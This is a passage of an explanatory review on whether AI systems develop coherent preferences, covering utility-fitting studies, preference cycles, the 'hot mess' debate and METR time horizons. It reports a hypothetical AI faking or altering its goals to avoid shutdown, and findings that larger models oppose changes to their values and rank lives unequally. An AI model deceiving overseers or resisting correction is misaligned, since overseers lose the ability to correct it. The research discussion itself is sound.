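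Competition might also pressure coherent systems to change their goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an agent can sometimes serve its present goal best by adopting a different one, because others will then treat it better. Omohundro had already mentioned an example, in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge and lets its enemies know.

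Suppose an AI system wants only paperclips, and its engineers will probably switch it off when they find out. If it keeps this goal and doesn't hide it, it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make a million paperclips, so it expects to make 100,000. It could instead change itself to care equally about paperclips and about what the engineers want. If they can see that the change is real, they leave it on and it makes 400,000, so the change serves its original goal better. A promise to look after the engineers wouldn't work, because they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe.

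For this to work, the system must care how others treat it, and they must be able to observe its goals at least partly. It must also expect that changing its goal would serve the old goal better than keeping it. Successfully pretending to change would serve the old goal even better. In the example, pretending yields a million paperclips if nobody finds out and none if somebody does, so it beats an honest change whenever the chance of being caught is below 60 per cent. The pressure therefore depends heavily on how well people can inspect a system's goals, and a large neural network's goals could be difficult to inspect. Miller and colleagues argue from game theory and report no experiments.

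They argue against the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They deny that every such combination can last in every environment, because a clever agent among powerful rivals will see advantages in changing its goals. They don't dispute that a very intelligent system could want only paperclips. If it were by far the most powerful agent, it would have no reason to change that goal.

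These advantages don't consistently favour good values. An agent may benefit from becoming more trustworthy or from becoming a more convincing blackmailer. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that would visibly hate to accept less than $80 will probably get $80.

Even a reputation for honesty can be a disadvantage. Suppose an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if he can't tell which it is, he will only raid the fields. If everyone knows the agent can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker will infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the agent loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, the honest agent loses 5 on average, while an agent known to be capable of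 lying loses 2.

A series of such bargains can leave an agent with a goal it would have hated at the start. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that agree to value both products equally. A third system then threatens war unless they adopt its own goal, which is to make thumbtacks and get rid of paperclips. The extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips under their shared goal, so they accept. The paperclip maker has agreed to each change for good reasons and now wants to destroy paperclips. It could have prevented this by agreeing to the first change only if any later change also had to serve its original goal.

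In the most extreme case, many equally advanced systems compete for scarce resources, and any that falls slightly behind will not survive. Each can gain an advantage by caring a little less about its original goal and a little more about whatever makes others cooperate with it or fear it. If they can't agree to stop, the survivors may end up with almost the same utility function, whatever they wanted at first. A concern for hospital patients would be lost as readily as a concern for paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that the systems could keep much of their original goals by agreeing to limit how much each changes them, but each would be tempted to cheat.

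## How coherent are the preferences that language models state?

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions about which of two things it prefers. The answers are choices, so the axioms apply to them, although a model may not act on its answers. In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* that the answers of large models were surprisingly coherent. They concluded that these models have acquired value systems of their own and aren't merely repeating biases from their training data.

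### From answers to utilities

They began with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question ten times in each order. If a model chose the kayak in 15 of the 20 answers, they recorded a probability of 0.75.

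Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the researchers used 8,965 of them to look for a set of utilities that would reproduce the model's answers. Since a model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way, each outcome x has a utility that varies randomly around an average μₓ with a spread σₓ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

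where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 0.8 and a coffee mug 0.2, both with a spread of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(0.6/0.71) ≈ 0.80, so the model should choose the kayak four times out of five.

A computer adjusts the averages and spreads until the predictions match the recorded answers as closely as possible. The researchers then checked whether the utilities also predicted the model's choices on other pairs. The utilities couldn't predict those choices if the model answered at random. The table compares GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, with a program that tosses a coin for each answer.

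| Measure | Coin tosses | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the more popular option | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Choices on new pairs that the utilities predict | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Sets of three outcomes that form a cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% |

Mazeika and colleagues write that preference cycles fall below 1 per cent in the largest models, but the logarithm they report for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5 per cent. Even so, utilities predicted choices better as models became more capable. The sample was 18 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. Predictive accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

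They also tested expected utility, using lotteries such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. If a model's answers imply utilities of 0.6 for $100 and −0.4 for nothing, the lottery should have a utility of 0.1. If its answers about the lottery imply 0.3 instead, the error is 0.2. These errors shrank as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.87. They also shrank with capability when the model had to work out the odds itself, for instance when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

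The results so far concern preference as a disposition to choose. To look for an internal state behind the choices, the researchers trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity while it processed a description of that outcome. The probe did little better than chance on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but nearly as well as the fitted utilities on one with 70 billion. So larger models contain information about how they will rank outcomes. This doesn't show that they want those outcomes, since a model could represent how good most people would think something is without preferring it.

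### A consistent price for a life

Some of the rankings were unwelcome. To find out how a model weighs lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are numbers that the answers determine. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, but b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, ten American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life.

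They found roughly that rate for GPT-4o. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and those above lives in the United States. It valued one atheist's life as much as about ten Christian lives, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Models deny such rankings when asked directly.

The exact rates deserve some caution because they come from fitted curves, and the researchers left out people and groups whose curves fitted badly. The descriptions also leave out what the rest of the world is like. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that believed cancer had already been cured might assign little value to the news that it had been cured. A model might likewise assume different circumstances behind the same number of lives in two countries.

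But even if the rates are only roughly right, they show that GPT-4o's preferences could be fairly coherent and still not be what its developers wanted. A rate of one to one, or one to ten, would have fitted the same kind of curve equally well.

The more coherent models did not have consistently better or worse values. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power through coercion, with a correlation of −0.64 between capability and liking for such power. They were also more opposed to changes in their own values. When the researchers described futures in which a model's present preference between two outcomes had reversed, larger models objected more to reversing their stronger preferences. The correlation between capability and acceptance of these reversals was also −0.64. A developer who wanted corrigible systems would welcome the first trend but not the second, though the second doesn't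 show that any model would resist retraining.

### Did the questions create the preferences?

A model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot say that it has no preference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. They therefore average the two orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as choosing each option half the time. Across many models, averaging made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate.

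This is a reasonable reply to the charge that the answers are meaningless, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent. The model could have a preferential gap, like the woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. An indifferent model should choose the money once the sum rises to $3,100, while a model with a gap might keep answering "A". Changes of $2,000 and $7,000 are too large to distinguish the two. The method treats every tie as indifference, so it can't show that a model's preferences are complete.

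The researchers also varied the wording and option labels, added typing errors, asked the questions in six other languages, and put them after long passages of computer code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little. The overall ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on one wording, though individual choices between options with similar utilities could still change.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raise a different objection: fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test of whether a model has real values. They think a better test is whether the model's choices change sensibly when the options change.

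### Making an option better

If you prefer a clean river to a new library, you should still prefer the river when it is even cleaner. Ajayi and colleagues tested this with 100 "ladders", each made of seven versions of an outcome from worst to best. They took the middle version from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write the others by strengthening or weakening whatever made the outcome desirable. They used GPT-5.5 as a judge and discarded ladders where its judgments didn't match the intended order.

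They then compared every rung with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking each question 20 times. This gives seven percentages for each pairing of a ladder with an unrelated outcome, and they should never fall from one rung to the next. If a model chooses the fourth rung over a library in 12 of 20 answers and the fifth in 9, it fails on that set of percentages.

On average, the models passed on 59.5 per cent of sets. But when they compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time, so the failures don't come from misunderstanding which rung is better. The table shows pass rates for the models that the researchers tested both with reasoning (working through the question before answering) and without it.

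| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped the three GPT-5.4 models a lot but made GLM-4.5 worse. Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and so did Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, which passed on 60 per cent of sets. This conflicts with the trend in *Utility Engineering*, but the effect of size is hard to isolate because companies often train small models on the answers of large ones.

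The test is strict in that a single small dip fails a whole set, even if the other percentages rise as they should. It is also lenient, because a model that rejects all seven rungs every time passes, as its percentages never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had unusually flat results, which may explain some of its high score. A dip also doesn't necessarily mean that the preferences form a cycle. A model that chooses the fourth rung over the library 90 per cent of the time and the fifth 80 per cent still usually prefers both to the library.

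The models clearly weren't answering at random. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted choices from the height of the rung, and tested it on new pairs. When they compared an answer in which the model chose the rung with one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability 92 per cent of the time, but only 66 per cent of the time after they shuffled the rungs. Overall, the models responded to improvements in the right direction, but not reliably from one step to the next.

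### One ranking or several?

Inconsistent answers could be random noise around a single ranking, as the utility model in *Utility Engineering* assumes. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models. They used four lists of 50 items and asked the models about every pair in each list. The models had to say which city is larger, which radioactive isotope lasts longer, which joke is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The first two questions have factual answers. The last came from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected human judgements on such dilemmas.

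Suppose a model chooses x over y in 70 per cent of answers and y over z in 60 per cent. If it has one ranking and the noise is the same for every item, it should choose x over z in at least 70 per cent. The models broke this rule by more than such noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

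A single ranking can produce some of these patterns if the noise is greater for some items than for others, as Mazeika and colleagues allow. Chawla and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they say that no single ranking can produce them, however noisy it is. Suppose a model values a car slightly more than a motorbike, and its opinion of both is steady, but its opinion of a mystery box varies wildly. It may choose the car over the motorbike every time, and either of them over the box only slightly more than half the time. That breaks the rule, even though the model has a single ranking with the box at the bottom. But uneven noise can't explain the cycle with the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because a model with one ranking would usually choose the higher of any two.

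A better explanation may be that the model has several rankings and uses a different one from answer to answer. This resembles the company board whose three directors each had a consistent ranking but produced a cycle when they voted. Chawla and colleagues fitted up to five rankings to each model's answers and estimated how often it used each. If it uses ranking i with probability πᵢ, the effective number of rankings is

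k = exp(−Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ)

which is 1 if it always uses the same ranking and 5 if it uses five equally often. The human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas fitted three rankings with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent, so k is about 2.6. The most common ranking spared children and pregnant women, while the second spared doctors and executives at their expense.

Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking on these dilemmas, similar to the most common human one. DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 4.89, close to the limit of five rankings. That figure is doubtful, because the method recovered up to four rankings well from artificial data but did worse with five.

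Allowing several rankings generally improved predictions on new pairs for the moral dilemmas and the isotopes, but made little or no difference for jokes and cities. Multiple rankings also can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma 4 31B broke the rule about noise on the moral dilemmas even though a single ranking fitted it best. Nor do several rankings necessarily reflect several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one, presumably because of confusion about Denver.

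### The order of investments and the size of a price

Some preferences are much more coherent. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described only by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models ranked the investments transitively in all or nearly all cases. They also rejected investments with a lower return and a higher risk than another on offer. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees.

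Features that should have been irrelevant nevertheless affected how strongly the models preferred one investment to another. Moving an investment to a different place on the list could change its value to a model, and so could adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one already there. A model gives each possible answer a score, and at a standard setting it chooses B over A with probability

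P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_B − u_A))

where u_A and u_B are the two scores. Suppose B leads by 2, so the model chooses it 88 per cent of the time. If a useless third investment reduces the lead to 1, the model chooses B over A 73 per cent of the time, and B is still its favourite. But if B had led by only 0.2, a much smaller shift could have put A ahead. The ranking is therefore stable except when two investments are nearly equal in value to the model.

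In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of someone's tastes and asked for the exact amount that person would pay for various flights, flats and hotel rooms. The answers are judgements about somebody else's preferences, which an AI assistant would need to book a trip.

Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay up to $200 for one hotel room and $260 for another, and the hotels charge $150 and $180. The traveller would gain $50 in value from the first room and $80 from the second, so the second hotel could raise its price by $30 before the traveller stopped preferring it. If the researchers ask the model directly for the size of that increase and it says $10, its answers conflict. Both answers still favour the second room at current prices, so a test that compared only rankings would not detect the conflict.

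Ford and colleagues found large conflicts of this sort, especially between the two ways of asking, and averaging over repeated answers didn't remove them. People show a similar pattern in preference reversals, where the prices they name for gambles conflict with their choices between them. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the traveller whatever she buys, which seems harmless for modest sums but might not be for a year's rent.

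### How the results can all be true

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose an agent sorts 500 outcomes into ten groups of 50, from terrible to wonderful. It always prefers an outcome from a better group, but it has settled every comparison within a group by tossing a coin, so it has no sensible ranking of the 50 outcomes in any group.

About 90 per cent of all pairs contain outcomes from different groups, and a utility function can predict all of these choices. It can also guess about half of the rest correctly, so it is right about 95 per cent of the time. Cycles can occur only among three outcomes from the same group. Fewer than 1 per cent of triples meet this condition, and a quarter of those form cycles, so about 0.24 per cent of all triples are cyclic. This agent is more coherent than GPT-4o by both measures, predictive accuracy and the rate of cycles.

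Its incoherence would show up quickly if someone asked only about outcomes in one group. The ladders do something like this, because they change an outcome in small steps and the model must get every step right. The moral dilemmas probably include many close calls too. But random pairs from the *Utility Engineering* list often contain something trivial and something momentous, such as a kayak and an asteroid.

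Another reason the investments are easy to rank consistently is that a model only has to apply one fixed formula that combines return and risk into a score. Any such formula gives a transitive ranking. The model has no comparably simple way to weigh religious freedom against an endangered species.

A model could therefore show both the high transitivity that Buchanan and Foster found and the cycles that Chawla and colleagues found. The trend with model size is harder to reconcile. Very small models may answer so erratically that almost any larger model is more coherent, while differences among recent models depend more on how companies train them. The ladders and the original questions also measure different things, so a model could improve on one and not the other.

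### Could someone exploit these preferences?

These researchers only asked the models questions, and the answers had no consequences, so no model lost anything by being inconsistent. Buchanan and Foster warn that someone could use a money pump to take money from the owner of a model with cyclic preferences, but they didn't try it, and the models they studied passed their test of transitivity.

The inconsistencies seem exploitable. There are about 20.7 million sets of three among 500 outcomes, so a cycle rate of 2.5 per cent implies around half a million cycles. A trader could exploit a model with only one of them, if he could find it and deliver the outcomes. But many of these cycles probably involve outcomes that the model values almost equally, so it might pay very little to swap one for another.

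A model that favours one place on the list could also lose value gradually. Suppose the first place adds 0.2 to an investment's score, and a trader repeatedly offers a new investment in first place that is worth 0.1 less than the one the model holds. If the model always chooses the higher score, it accepts every time. After 20 swaps it has lost 2 points of value, and it would choose its original investment over its present one whichever was listed first. The models reject offers with both a lower return and a higher risk, so each new investment would have to offer a slightly higher return for too much extra risk. Nobody has reported trying this, and a model that remembered its earlier holdings might refuse.

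### Where the consistency comes from

Losses might have made the models more consistent during training, but none of these studies provides evidence of it, and there are simpler explanations.

More capable models may state more coherent preferences partly because they understand the questions better. A model that can't follow a description will answer almost at random, and random answers form cycles. A model that has learned what people value can also reproduce much of their ranking, since most writers agree that curing a disease is better than receiving a mug.

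Imitation of human writing would also explain why larger models' utilities resemble one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because companies train their models on much of the same text. Ajayi and colleagues found that models with reasoning passed their test on 89 per cent of sets about life and species, but only 43 per cent of those about religion and 39 per cent of those about personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. Chawla and colleagues likewise trace a model's several rankings to the incompatible values of the many people who wrote its training texts and rated its answers.

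Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a payment drops steeply at first and then flattens as the delay grows. More capable models came closer to this shape, which is also typical of people. But hyperbolic discounting can make preferences reverse when both payments are delayed by the same amount. Suppose a model divides the value of a payment n months away by 1 + 0.1n. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, because $1,200/1.3 is only $923. If both payments were a year further off, they would be worth $455 and $480, so it would prefer the larger one.

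Such a reversal would expose the model to the same kind of loss as Parfit's man who cared less about anything more than twelve months away. The researchers didn't test whether a model would reverse as the dates approached. But if losses had shaped these preferences, we would expect them to have removed this pattern, whereas imitating people would produce it.

Later training also has a large effect. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated assembly of citizens, using six artificial citizens for each question. Its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to adopt whatever attitude to risk they chose. Both models learned from examples of the new preferences, without having to lose money through their old ones.

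GLM-4.5 provides what looks like the strongest evidence that such training makes preferences more coherent, but the comparison isn't quite fair. It passed the ladder test on 79.5 per cent of sets, while an earlier version that had learned only to predict text passed on 10.1 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues scored the earlier version by its exact internal probabilities, so even the tiniest dip counted as a failure. When they measured how closely each version's results followed a rising curve, the earlier version did slightly better, at 0.964 against 0.957.

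Testing whether losses make a model more consistent would need a design like the one Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu used on people. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same trades and let only one lose money when its choices formed a cycle. If that copy became more consistent than the other on new kinds of outcome, the losses would be the likely cause. The researchers could then check which preferences had changed and whether anyone would think the new ones better.

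## Do more capable models act more coherently?

A model's stated preferences may be a poor guide to how it behaves when it has work to do. If coherence pressure were strong, we might expect capable systems to act more coherently than weak ones, since they should be better at noticing when they are working against themselves. In an essay, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher at Google, proposed instead that the more intelligent something is, the more its behaviour tends to be a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-defeating actions. He was responding to the fear that a very intelligent AI system would pursue one wrong goal with complete consistency.

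Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with an informal survey. Four people listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five raters then sorted the entries by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. The raters had or were working towards doctorates, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis, and he described coherence as how well a single fixed utility function would account for an entry's behaviour, how well its goals fitted together, and how far it avoided undermining itself.

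The raters judged more intelligent creatures, institutions and machines to be less coherent. They also judged machines to be much less coherent than living things of similar intelligence. But they often disagreed about coherence, though not much about intelligence, so they may have understood the question about coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot.

Some of them may have mistaken complexity for incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and seem less so only because people understand fewer of its actions. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader made a similar point about an oak tree. An oak seems coherent because a simple description covers most of what it does, even though an oak that needed water wouldn't pull a lever in a box to get it.

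The same reader thought the result for institutions could have come from how they were chosen. An institution can become well known by being intelligent or by being coherent, and one that is neither is rarely listed. Among the listed institutions, the less intelligent ones will therefore tend to be more coherent, even if intelligence and coherence are unrelated among institutions in general.

Even if the raters were right, incoherent systems could still be dangerous. People kill amoebas when they pour bleach down a drain, even if amoebas are the more coherent species. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effectiveness still rises from 8 to 40. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore suggests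 asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings, and finds Sohl-Dickstein's arguments too weak for his conclusions.

### Constant errors and scattered errors

Sohl-Dickstein later co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the raters' opinions with measurements of how much a model's mistakes stay the same or vary between attempts.

Suppose a bridge is 100 metres long, and a model that we ask four times answers 101, 105, 101 and 105. Its average answer is 103, so it has a bias of 3. Each answer is 2 away from that average, so the variance is 2² = 4. The squared errors are 1, 25, 1 and 25, with an average of 13, which is also what we get from

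error = bias² + variance = 9 + 4

Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, which here is 4/13, or about 0.31. A model that answered 103 every time would score 0, and one that alternated between 97 and 103 would score 1. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers did the same calculation with the probabilities a model gave to the answers, counting the right answer as 1 and the others as 0.

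The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. For each knowledge question, they collected 30 answers, varying the examples in the prompt.

On every task and with every model, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Errors were also more incoherent in a model's longer attempts at a question than in its shorter attempts at the same question. Telling a model to reason for longer, however, improved its answers and, for every model but Sonnet 4, made the errors slightly less incoherent. *The Hot Mess of AI* suggests that a model with a larger reasoning budget is better at going back and correcting itself.

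The effect of model size depended on how difficult the questions were. The researchers grouped questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they used reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. On the easier groups, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest group, larger models' errors were more incoherent, because bias shrank faster than variance as model size increased.

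A more artificial experiment produced the same pattern. Hägele and colleagues trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that looks for the lowest point of a bowl by taking fixed-length steps in the steepest downhill direction. They then let each model take its own steps, with each step starting where the previous one ended. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They concluded that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

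Averaging several answers reduces their variance but doesn't change their bias. With o4-mini, the researchers averaged up to 32 answers to each question, and the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, as expected in theory. If we average the bridge answers in independent sets of four, the variance should fall from 4 to 1 and the error incoherence from 0.31 to 0.10. The averages would be more consistent than the single answers but would still centre on 103. Averaging is also of little use once a system acts in the world, because the system usually can't undo an action and try again.

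Hägele and colleagues take their results as some evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine a system that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

The researchers make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing. If the training data gave the length of the bridge as 103 metres, a perfectly trained model would say 103 every time, and its error incoherence would be zero. They believe their own tasks had no serious fault of this kind. Where there is one, they worry that it will account for most of the error as models improve, because better training removes the other sources of error but not this one.

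### Can a model with scattered errors have a steady goal?

Critics objected that none of this concerns the coherence of a model's goals. Suppose the model that answered 101 and 105 improves, and now answers 100, 102, 100 and 102. Every answer is closer to the truth, but the squared bias and the variance are now both 1, so error incoherence has risen from 0.31 to 0.5. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a model whose errors are tiny and almost entirely due to variance. Its error incoherence is close to 1, but that is no reason to think it won't pursue goals that conflict with ours. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent, because its answers have no variance.

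The same critique disputes how the paper presents the effect of model size. When the researchers tested Google's Gemma 3 models, error incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest one. The critique also rejects the lesson drawn from the imitated steps. According to the critique, the small models had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were heading for some other low point.

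Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Very few of the ways a complicated system could behave amount to pursuing one fixed objective, so a system picked at random would almost certainly not pursue one. The critique's reply, quoted from Claude Opus 4.5, is that a system picked at random wouldn't write grammatical English either. Companies put great effort into building systems that can finish long and difficult tasks, rather than picking systems at random.

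One of the researchers accepted part of the criticism, saying that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also said that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially about superintelligence. The team revised both the paper and its blog post, and the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* at ICLR, a machine learning conference, now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence". The team still says that larger models' errors are more incoherent in several settings. The evidence supports their more cautious conclusion that larger models are not consistently more coherent in their errors.

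According to the critique, the paper assumes away models that only pretend to share our goals. An author rejected this objection, replying that such a model would show up as biased because it would consistently bring about something people didn't want. That is true once the model acts, but on questions that graders can check, the method would find no more bias in a model that only wants their approval than in an honest one.

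There is also some doubt about why longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors. Models reason for longer about hard questions, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question and found them about equally accurate. But another critic pointed out that a short argument may plausibly support only one of the possible answers, whereas a long one could support any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more no matter who made them, and the result would reflect the questions rather than the models.

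This could well explain some of the results on multiple-choice questions. It seems less likely to explain the results on imitated steps, where a model starts each step from where the last one ended, so random slips add up unless something corrects them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, a single explanation is unlikely to fit all the tasks.

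### Will a model work harder for what it prefers?

A more direct way to connect preferences with behaviour is to offer a model something it prefers and see whether it does better work. Zhou and Ackerman did this in June 2026 with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies, and fitted utilities to its choices by the method of *Utility Engineering*. These utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, so by this test the models' preferences were very coherent.

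The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese into English. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models then picked the better entry in each pair without knowing which outcome went with which entry. The researchers collected 8,400 pairs.

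The entries with the better prize won 51.2 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. If the models had worked harder for what they preferred, those entries should have won clearly more than half the time. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

A result like this could mean that the models always do their best, or that the judges can't tell good work from bad. To rule these out, Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt. The table shows how often the first kind of entry beat the second, excluding ties.

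| Entries compared | First kind won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize against a less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea to do well against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models could write better essays when the prompt urged them to, and the judges noticed the improvement. But the size of the prize made no difference, and the essays were no better when the prize was saving 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. Letting the models reason before writing didn't help either.

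In the last row of the table, however, the models did worse work when winning would have paid for something harmful, so they don't ignore the consequences of their work. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that companies had probably trained the models to avoid. That training may have taught the models to hold back from harmful projects without teaching them to try harder for the outcomes they rank highly.

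Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences found by asking models to make choices are not necessarily a safety concern. This is fair as far as effort goes, but a preference can matter without affecting effort. A model that decides which patients a hospital treats first can favour some of them without trying harder on their behalf. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier experiment by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models, because they cost too much to run.

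The result matters for coherence pressure because a system will reform its preferences in response to losses, the first of Grace's three routes, only if it cares about those losses. A trader could exploit the choices of a model with cyclic preferences. But if the model makes no extra effort to get what it prefers, it is hard to see why it would try to find and remove the cycle. Its makers might remove it if they were the ones losing money.

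### Staying on task for hours

The models in *The Hot Mess of AI* are now more than a year old, and newer ones can finish much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put that horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

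These figures are approximate. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and it described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. A horizon of 16 hours means that the model fails half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours, though the model may work much faster than a person.

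But the trend is too large for these problems to explain, and it is good evidence that models have become steadier. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any uncorrected slip ruins it. To succeed half the time, the model has to get each step right with probability 0.993, because 0.993¹⁰⁰ is about 0.5. With 1,000 steps, it needs 0.9993. A model that often forgot what it was doing or undid its own work could not be this reliable.

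This is consistent with the finding that errors are more scattered on longer tasks. Time horizons show how often models fail, and error incoherence shows whether the failures resemble one another. A model could finish nearly every long task, and its few failures could still all be different.

Longer horizons count against the broader idea that more intelligent machines are bound to be an incoherent "hot mess". Sohl-Dickstein said that a joint rise in intelligence and coherence would be a warning sign of the more frightening kind of misalignment. Longer horizons seem to be such a sign, at least for behaviour within a single task.

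An agent can work steadily through a task and still have values that don't fit together. The company's purchasing program, which has cyclic preferences among three suppliers, might spend a whole day comparing contracts, moving orders and checking deliveries without losing track of what it was doing. The next month it would change supplier again just as carefully, at a cost of another £100. Greater steadiness would help it make each change without mistakes, but would not make its preferences consistent.

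A language model could do something similar if it has several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues think some models do. Suppose a model adopts one ranking at the start of each task and uses it throughout. On Monday it spends hours redesigning a database and puts privacy ahead of cost in every decision. On Tuesday it redesigns another database for the same owner, this time consistently putting cost ahead of privacy. Both redesigns would count as successes on METR's test.

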